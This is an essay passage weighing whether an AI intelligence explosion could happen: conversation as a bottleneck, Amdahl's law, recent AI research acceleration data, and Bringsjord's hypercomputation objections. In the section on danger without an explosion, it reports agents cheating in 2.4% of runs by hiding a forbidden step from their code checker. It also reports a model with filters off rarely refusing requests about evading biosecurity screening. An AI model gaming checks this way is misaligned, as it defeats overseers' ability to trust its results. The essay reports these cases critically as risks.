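Taken literally, the first premise is false if no machine can match an average person at everything, including conversation. Chalmers has a version of the argument that avoids this problem because it doesn't mention intelligence. It needs only some ability G that is *self-amplifying*, meaning that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems with still more. His example is programming. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, and that system can build a better one, and so on, programming ability explodes. He also points out that the process could in principle start from a system well below human level overall, although people are the clearest example of a system with the required ability.

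Other abilities rise along with G only if they correlate with it. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for doing science than for being happy. Conversational ability might not correlate with G. In that case, the result would be a system that designs algorithms far better than any person but can't tell that "The costumes were lovely" means "no".

Chalmers thinks that any intelligence explosion among machines deliberately built without certain abilities would be limited. He doubts that the limits would last, because somebody would eventually build AIs with abilities like ours, "if only through brain emulation". But if conversation is beyond computers, emulation can't supply it, so that limit could be permanent. A limited explosion might not count as a rise in general intelligence, but it could still transform science, industry and war.

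*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) distinguishes two broad abilities in AI research. Implementation is writing code, fixing it and running experiments. Research taste is deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them. Neither is open conversation, although both involve language.

Their experiment gives an idea of how much language this kind of research needs. The model under test, the Researcher, never writes experiment code but describes an experiment in words to a second model, the Coder, which writes the program, runs it and sends back a report. The Researcher can also ask how the work is going and cancel it. These exchanges have a fixed task, misunderstandings tend to show up in the results, and the Researcher doesn't have to work out whether the Coder is being polite.

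In practice, too, an AI model can be good at solving hard problems but bad at understanding people. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement rather than a measurement. Mowshowitz adds that the model is very useful to people who set up its work so that the work doesn't require much wisdom.

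### Why talk might still matter

Real research involves more social interaction than the exchanges between a Researcher and a Coder. People have to agree on which results to trust, managers decide which team gets the computers, and someone has to persuade investors to pay for more. In Landgrebe and Smith's argument, the machine also needs people's help to get started.

Researchers also develop their judgement partly by talking. To test how well AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, needed reliable human opinions for comparison. They had experienced researchers score proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores, and found the discussion important for reaching a high level of agreement. A machine that couldn't take part in such discussions might never learn what its colleagues had come to agree on.

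These are good reasons to expect a machine that converses badly to be frustrating to work with, but they don't show that it couldn't contribute to an intelligence explosion. People can do the talking for it. For example, Anthropic's employees, bankers and lawyers handled its recent stock market flotation, and its models didn't have to persuade anyone. When a machine does need to change someone's mind, the persuasion studies suggest that it can often do so in a short written exchange.

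Machines also don't have to talk to one another as people do. They can exchange code, data and complete records of what they have tried. In the debate over Chalmers's paper, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn worried that AI would lack the culture that human intelligence depends on. Chalmers replied that engineers can build in culture too, by surrounding an AI with other intelligent systems. That culture needn't include everyday conversation.

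People could still withhold their help. Chalmers includes money and other social resources among the things an explosion might lack, and he thinks the most likely obstacles are motivational, meaning that people or machines choose not to continue. A machine that nobody understood or trusted would give people a reason to stop.

### How much a human-speed remainder slows things down

Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days, including ten days of work that only people can do, such as agreeing on what to try next and getting funding approved. Even if machines did everything else instantly, the project would still take ten days, so better machines could make it at most ten times faster.

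In general, if a share s of the work stays at human speed and machines do the rest k times faster, the total speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

This is always less than 1/s. Computer engineers know the rule as Amdahl's law. The table shows how it works out.

| Share at human speed | Machines 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
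| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Machines could at most double the pace of AI research if conversation with people made up half the work, but could speed it up almost a hundredfold if conversation made up only 1%. The possible speedup therefore depends less on whether machines can converse perfectly than on how much of the work requires that ability.

The limit applies to the pace of progress, not to how far it can go. At ten times the present pace, a decade of progress would take a year, and many people would call that an explosion. The human share of the work can also shrink. A company could hold fewer meetings, give its machines a standing budget, or accept a machine's judgement where a person's would be better but slower. The limit is firm only if the human part is both essential and impossible to shorten.

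The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a similar argument about the whole economy in 2017. As machines make some tasks cheap and fast, the essential tasks that are hard to improve hold everything else back, as a weak link limits the strength of a chain. A simplified version of the kind of formula they used, for one human task and one machine task, is

output = [s × h<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − s) × m<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

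Here h is the speed of the human work, m is the speed of the machine work, and ρ (rho) measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. With h = 1, m = k and ρ = −1, this is the speed-up formula above. As ρ approaches zero, output becomes h<sup>s</sup> × m<sup>1−s</sup>, which has no upper limit as m grows. With 10% human work and machines 1,000 times faster, the speed-up is 9.9 when ρ = −1 and about 500 when ρ approaches zero. People who expect an explosion and people who expect a bottleneck disagree partly about which version resembles AI research.

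Computing power could also limit an intelligence explosion, perhaps more than conversation does, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the version without an upper limit and treats researchers' labour and computing power as roughly equally important. The rate at which researchers find better methods then grows with the square root of their labour, so tripling that rate with the same computers takes nine times the labour.

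Researchers have recently built several models of whether progress could still accelerate with a fixed stock of chips. Jaffe and Sherburn cite a 2025 analysis by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of such a "software-only intelligence explosion". Roughly speaking, if doubling cumulative research effort makes AI software more than twice as good, each round of improvement leads to a faster one. If the gain is smaller, progress slows, as in the example where the gains kept halving. This is the proportionality thesis in a form that economists can try to measure. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some models of this kind predict that many years of progress at the current rate could happen in months.

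### Research with answers that a machine can check

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon. A model has a one-hour horizon if it completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software work with answers that a program can check.

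The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

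Models' time horizons also look much shorter in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time and compares METR-style estimates with figures from inside two AI companies. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes this to real work being far messier. Some of that messiness may well come from conversation, since colleagues give vague instructions, change their minds and leave out what they think is obvious. If so, poor conversation already limits machines in research, though the figures don't show how much.

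Mathematics is a clearer case. In September 2026 Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents working for OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which the company denies having seen. In November people working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a proof produced with Anthropic's Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

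Checking a proof in Lean removes one of the main reasons for mathematicians to talk. Normally the author of a long proof has to persuade expert colleagues that it works, which can take years of seminars and letters. With Lean, ten thousand agents can rely on one another's results without knowing anything about one another, provided each result passes the check. But people chose the problem the agents worked on, and AI research has nothing quite like Lean for testing whether a new idea is any good.

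AI researchers often use benchmarks instead. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deceiving users or flattering them by agreeing with their mistakes. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read about earlier methods, propose a new one, write it up as a short paper, train the small model for about half an hour, and get a score. It then posted the result to a forum where the other agents could read it and build on the code.

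The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150.

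The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues say. People couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 methods, so some of it is luck. People had also chosen the faults and the benchmarks. Still, the agents completed a full cycle of research while communicating only through a shared forum and a leaderboard, and nothing in the set-up required one agent to understand what another had only hinted at.

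### Deciding what is worth doing

Machines look weaker when no program can score the answer. In the test by Baig, Joren and Benton, a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and says which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced person. Guessing would get 50%, so the model beat chance by about nine pairs. Sarah Wang (November 2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, reported a rerun with newer models, in which two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Getting better at mathematics apparently doesn't make a model agree with experts about research.

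*IdeaTaste* (2026) finds a similar weakness on a larger scale. Six models read the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with work people published in 2026. The models proposed the kinds of tasks and methods that people were working on, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Because a proposal nobody else thought of might be original, experts also rated proposals without knowing who had written them. They gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals whose ideas matched no human paper.

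METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff then judged the tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of them useful. But the best recent models had reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

These results fit the idea that good judgement comes from belonging to a community of researchers and talking with them. They could also result from the way companies train models, which is to reward right answers. That is easy in programming and mathematics, but hard where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has recently accelerated mainly in those two subjects, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

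TasteVal helps separate the two explanations because it measures research taste by results rather than experts' opinions. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models eight problems like those at leading AI companies, such as choosing training data for a model. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. Every model and expert worked through the same Coder and had 40 hours on one powerful chip. A model that reached the expert's final score in half the computing time counted as having twice the expert's taste.

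The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 on this measure, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the leading models' scores have doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, so the models are mainly getting quicker at reaching a good result. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month trend into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model, its estimated chance of an explosion through better research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. Its middle estimate for when superintelligence arrives moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive substitution because it assumes that the trend continues and applies to real research.

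So a machine can choose experiments better than experts do and still disagree with them about which proposals are promising. The TasteVal problems were easy to check and gave quick feedback, so the models could learn from their mistakes without discussing them. But the result of a two-year project won't be known for two years, and until then anyone judging the proposal has to rely mostly on colleagues' opinions. If conversation limits AI research, it probably does so in slow, hard-to-measure work like this. An intelligence explosion could perhaps continue for a long time without such work, through improvements in whatever machines can measure.

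### The pace inside one company

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where AI already does much of the research. In 2026, a team from METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal records and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic's models are improving at roughly twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively credits about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

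Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power for training, so to double the overall pace, researchers would have to find better methods two to three times as fast. By the square-root rule, that takes four to nine times the labour. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, so she estimates roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

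If the twelvefold speedup is right, Amdahl's law implies that no more than about 8% of the researchers' original work still goes at human speed. All their meetings, arguments and attempts to persuade managers would have to fit into that 8%. Informal self-reports are weak evidence, and Cotra's figure depends on her assumptions about computing power, but neither suggests that conversation takes up half the job. Conversation could still become the main limit later, because work done at human speed takes up a larger share of the total time as everything else gets faster.

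METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI R&D from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material includes the analysis of various bottlenecks, which is where one would look for how much human conversation slows the work.

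### Danger without an explosion

Even a proof that an intelligence explosion is impossible wouldn't make AI safe, because a machine could help somebody make a biological weapon without being better than people at conversation or at designing machines. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model was highly capable on biology benchmarks relevant to misuse. An early version with its outer filters switched off also rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it, and the versions with full safeguards refused throughout.

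Poor understanding of people can itself be a hazard. A powerful system that misreads its instructions may not ask what they meant, and may do a great deal of damage before anyone notices. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by hiding a forbidden step from the program that checked their code. The researchers caught and excluded these cases, but a system that runs a power grid could behave the same way without being superintelligent.

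In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, though it thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Research tasks that still ran at human speed would delay more dangerous systems, but perhaps not by enough. If those tasks held AI research to ten times the old pace, governments would have about a year to respond, mostly through conversation, to progress that once took a decade.

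## Whether computers could build something that exceeds computation

An intelligence explosion could also fail if far exceeding human intelligence takes more than computation and computers can only build more computers. Bringsjord argued this in 2012 in *Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle*, a reply to Chalmers.

A machine that took half a second over its first step, a quarter of a second over its second, an eighth over its third, and so on would complete infinitely many steps in one second. It could run any program and light a lamp if the program stopped. If the lamp were still dark after a second, the program would run forever. The machine would therefore solve the halting problem, which would make it a hypercomputer, a machine that does more than compute. Mathematicians have described several devices of this kind, but nobody has built one.

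### Bringsjord's levels

Bringsjord sorts machines into levels by what they can compute. Turing machines are at level M2, and anything more powerful is at M3. As Chalmers reports it, the main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary AI is at M2.
2. A system at M2 can never create a system at M3.
3. So a chain of AIs, each building the next, never leaves M2.
4. AI++, intelligence as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's, would have to be at M3.
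5. So the chain never reaches AI++.

Another argument is that AI can't even reach the human level if people are at M3 and the resources they have for making AI are only at M2.

Bringsjord repeated the main claim in a podcast interview, Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022). He said the Singularity is mathematically impossible because "a machine at one level cannot create a machine at another level". He called this an elementary fact that Turing knew.

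It is easy to prove that computers can't create anything that exceeds computation if "create" means "write a program for". Suppose that each AI writes the program for the next, forever, without outside help. Let F(n, x) be the answer that generation n gives to question x. One Turing machine can compute F. It runs the first program to get the second, the second to get the third, and so on until it has program n, then runs that on x. So even an endless chain of AIs can't compute anything that a single Turing machine couldn't.

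### Three families of logic

Bringsjord made a version of this case using logic in a talk at Oxford in September 2013. The slides, *What Does Watson 2.0 Tell us About the Philosophy, Theory, & Future* (Bringsjord and Sundar G. 2013), sort formal logics into three families, or "rays". The first contains simple systems, such as the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and includes the output of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The second starts with the logic of "every" and "some" and adds ways to reason about time, knowledge and duty. The third allows infinitely long sentences, such as "0 is not the largest number, and 1 is not, and 2 is not", and so on forever.

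The slides label parts of the argument for the Singularity "False!" whichever family AI belongs to. An AI confined to a weaker logic would certainly miss some of what a stronger one can express. But people also write only finite sentences, such as "No number is the largest", and an ordinary computer can store that sentence and check proofs about it. In 2013, Bringsjord's own laboratory published a paper on getting machines to produce and check proofs in infinitary logic, with "Small Steps Toward Hypercomputation" in the title.

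### Intelligence inside the Turing limit

Chalmers replies first that intelligence doesn't depend on computational level. If people are at M2, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, yet they differ enormously in intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think any human is near the top of M2, so both AI+ and AI++ might be possible within it.

The levels don't account for time or memory, which makes them a very crude measure of intelligence. A ten-year-old with unlimited paper and patience could follow the rules of a universal Turing machine by hand and eventually compute anything a supercomputer can, so the child and the supercomputer are equal by Bringsjord's measure.

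A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity argued in 2009 that if a Turing machine A can create B, then A can already do whatever B does, so no Turing machine can create one more intelligent than itself. By the same reasoning, the short program that trains a language model could already converse before training began, because it could train the model and then run it. Here, what a machine "can" do includes anything it might do after years of work on itself. An intelligence explosion would consist of years of work by machines on machines, so the argument doesn't rule one out.

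Bringsjord says in the interview that machines have only speed left to gain, and that speed isn't intelligence. Nobody thinks less of Proust for taking a long time over a sentence. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello, 2012) adds the example of aliens who play perfect chess by a method we already know, on faster hardware than ours, and says we wouldn't be very impressed.

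The known method is to work through every possible continuation to the end of the chess game. There are far more possible games than atoms in the observable universe, so no realistic hardware could do this. Programs that beat grandmasters needed better ways of choosing which moves to consider, and that improvement in method happened entirely within M2.

Speed also matters more than the remark about Proust suggests. A machine with Aristotle's abilities that ran a million times faster would do 2,000 years of thinking in under 18 hours. In a reply printed with the chapter, Vinge calls a sped-up machine of human ability "weak superhumanity" and expects superhuman intelligence to involve much more than speed.

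Someone could still define intelligence by computing power. In *A computability argument against superintelligence*, Wiedermann (2012) models minds as systems that interact with the world and keep changing, and finds them more powerful than classical Turing machines. These systems form an infinite hierarchy, with human intelligence at one level and superintelligence anywhere above it. But this doesn't show whether a machine must be above humans in the hierarchy to be much better than them at designing AI.

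### Running a device and building one

In his next reply, about the word "create", Chalmers argues that computability theory limits what a machine can do with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If an AI could also observe and manipulate non-computational processes in nature, its computable outputs might lead to the assembly of a super-Turing machine.

A computer that can simulate a calculating device can usually also do the device's work, since a simulated calculator gives real sums. An M2 machine can't simulate an M3 device, because it would then be computing something uncomputable. But it could print instructions for building one without being able to work out what the device would do.

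If "create" includes printing instructions, a machine can create one more powerful than itself. For example, a ticket printer's controller might have a small fixed memory and print the same page every time. Such a controller is far weaker than a Turing machine, and can't check whether an arbitrarily long row of brackets balances. Yet the page could hold the complete rules of a universal Turing machine, which are quite short. Anyone who followed them with enough tape would have a machine more powerful than the printer.

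In 1939 Turing described machines that follow ordinary finite rules but can also consult an "oracle", a source of answers to some uncomputable question. A computer can write out those rules, but it can't produce the oracle, which would have to come from nature.

If physics allowed the lamp machine, a factory run by an ordinary computer could build it, and no theorem about Turing machines rules this out. The computer would use the same kinds of commands that build a car, such as fetching a part or tightening a bolt.

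It might be physically impossible, though. By the 144th step, the lamp machine would have to act in less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10<sup>−44</sup> seconds, below which current theories of physics are unreliable. Other designs have their own difficulties, and nobody knows whether any physical process could serve as an oracle. Chalmers's reply shows only that whether computers could build something that exceeds computation is a question for physics.

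The computer would also have trouble confirming that its new device worked. If the lamp came on to indicate that a program halts, the computer could check by running the program until it stopped, but if the lamp stayed dark, no amount of waiting would prove that the program never halts. A finite list of correct answers wouldn't show that the device exceeded computation either, since an ordinary table could supply the same answers. The computer, like people, would have to rely on the physics behind the device.

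### Why tossing coins doesn't help

A computer-run factory could build at least one existing device that no program could imitate exactly. A Geiger counter beside a radioactive sample can produce random binary digits. If the decays are truly random, the endless sequence of digits is almost certainly uncomputable, because all the sequences that programs can print fit on one numbered list, and the chance that a random sequence is on that list is zero.

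This isn't enough to compute an uncomputable function, because the digits aren't the answers to any particular question. A Turing machine can replace a program that tosses 100 coins by going through every sequence of tosses, and a similar method works when the number of tosses has no limit. The machine runs the program on all the sequences side by side, a few steps of each at a time. Whenever a run stops after k tosses, the machine adds 1/2<sup>k</sup>, the probability of that sequence, to the score of the answer the run gave. If the program is right at least two-thirds of the time, the right answer's score eventually passes 1/2, and no wrong answer's score can.

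An unfair coin could let a machine go beyond computation if the binary digits of its chance of heads listed which programs stop. The machine could estimate those digits by tossing the coin repeatedly, with roughly four times as many tosses for each further digit. The coin would be an oracle, but only because somebody or something had put the answers into its bias.

### If people are above the limit

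Chalmers's other two replies concern the claim that people are at M3. He sees little reason to believe it, since he thinks the arguments from Gödel's theorem fail, and Bringsjord offers no other argument for it in the 2012 paper.

In the Mind Matters interview, Bringsjord suggests a reason, which is that he suspects no program could work out what a sentence means in an arbitrary context. He thinks this might be provable. For example, "The camera ate the mouse" sounds absurd, but it makes sense from a cameraman who has just been asked whether he caught a passing mouse on film. If no program can do this, he adds, the Turing test will be harder to pass than its supporters expect. He had earlier conceded that machines would pass it.

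Even a proof would have the same gap as his argument about software developers. To outdo a Turing machine, people would have to understand the sentence in *every* context, and they often misunderstand one another.

Chalmers replies that if people are natural systems at M3, their intelligence presumably rests on non-computational processes in nature. He sees no obvious reason why engineers couldn't use those processes in an artificial system, which would then be AI at M3, though not an ordinary computer. Bringsjord assumes that our resources for making AI stop at M2, which is an odd limit on engineers who are themselves at M3.

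A fertility clinic illustrates the oddity. If people are at M3 and a computer controls the equipment that fertilises an egg, then commands from an M2 system help to produce an M3 system, a baby. Bringsjord could object that the baby is M3 because of the egg and sperm, not the computer's commands. But an engineer is free to use materials that contribute what the commands do not.

He could also deny that people are wholly natural. The Oxford slides place subjective consciousness in an "incorporeal realm" that no third-person description can capture. An article on Mind Matters (2024) goes further, arguing that only something better at solving the halting problem could have produced the human mind, and that the series must lead back to a non-computational intelligence for which the halting problem is no obstacle. This is at least a consistent way to hold that lower levels never create higher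 ones. But it rejects the idea that evolution alone produced us, which is a lot to give up for a premise that the ticket printer already puts in doubt.

The two arguments therefore depend on Chalmers's replies in different ways:

| Chalmers's reply | If he is right | If he is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| There is room for AI++ inside M2 | The main argument fails, even if computers never get past M2 | AI++ needs M3, so the main argument depends on whether computers can build M3 devices |
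| A computer might assemble an M3 device | Neither argument can assume that AI stays at M2 | AI that starts at M2 stays there, which matters only if M2 is too low |
| There is little reason to put people at M3 | The argument that AI can't catch up with people has no support | Ordinary AI can't match people at everything |
| Engineers could use whatever puts people at M3 | People could build AI at M3 themselves | AI never fully reaches the human level |

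The best case for Bringsjord is that Chalmers is wrong on all four points. If Chalmers is right only that M2 has enough room, AI might never do everything people do but could still become far better than people at designing machines.

### The charge of faith

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello make a more modest claim, that people who believe in the Singularity do so on faith. They class it with events that are weighty, unseen and remote in time, such as the miracles of Christianity, and recognise three bases for believing in such an event:

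- *Rationalism* requires a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable.
- *Empiricism* requires direct perception of the event or being in question, perhaps with some deduction added.
- *Fideism* is belief with little or no evidence.

They take their grades of evidence from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, whose scale has nine points. The middle one is "counterbalanced", where a rational person wouldn't bet either way. The four above it, in ascending order, are "probable", "beyond reasonable doubt", "evident" and "certain".

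They accept that Chalmers's argument is valid, so the dispute is over its premises. To show that human-level AI isn't certain, they suppose that people are like infinite-time Turing machines (which, like the lamp machine, can continue past infinitely many steps), and that both AI and the process of creating it are at the Turing level. These assumptions are consistent, and together they imply that AI never reaches the human level. This proves very little, because no forecast follows from logic alone, and it is just as consistent to suppose that the sun won't rise tomorrow. They also say that human-level AI isn't beyond reasonable doubt, because nobody has refuted beyond reasonable doubt the idea that minds hypercompute. This argument is stronger, but it still assumes that the process of creating AI is at the Turing level, which Chalmers had challenged.

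Their case against "probable" relied partly on what machines couldn't do at the time. A sharp toddler, they wrote, "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use language, and no machine could write a program from a mathematical description of a function, even one simple enough for a beginners' class. In an abstract with the same title, Bringsjord and Bringsjord had counted the toddler's advantage as evidence against the Singularity. Vinge thought the programming task sounded feasible even for computers of 2012. Language models now routinely write such programs, and judges mistake them for adults in typed conversation. These results have to count as evidence for the Singularity if the toddler's advantage counted as evidence against it.

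They also say that nobody may claim that AI+ will probably surpass people without saying what the difference in intelligence is, and that this difference must be stated in terms of which functions each can compute. But a comparison doesn't always require such an account. People could tell that one bath was hotter than another long before anyone knew what heat was, and a chess player who loses every game to a machine knows that the machine is better, even without a theory of chess ability.

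In one respect their standard is too lenient. It accepts an argument if each premise is probable, even when the premises are unlikely to all be true. If human-level AI has a 70% chance, AI+ has a 70% chance given AI, and AI++ has a 70% chance given AI+, then the chance of reaching AI++ by this route is only about 34%. On those figures, someone could meet the standard for rational belief in the Singularity and still expect it not to happen. Chalmers thinks a much smaller chance is enough to act on. He writes that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now.
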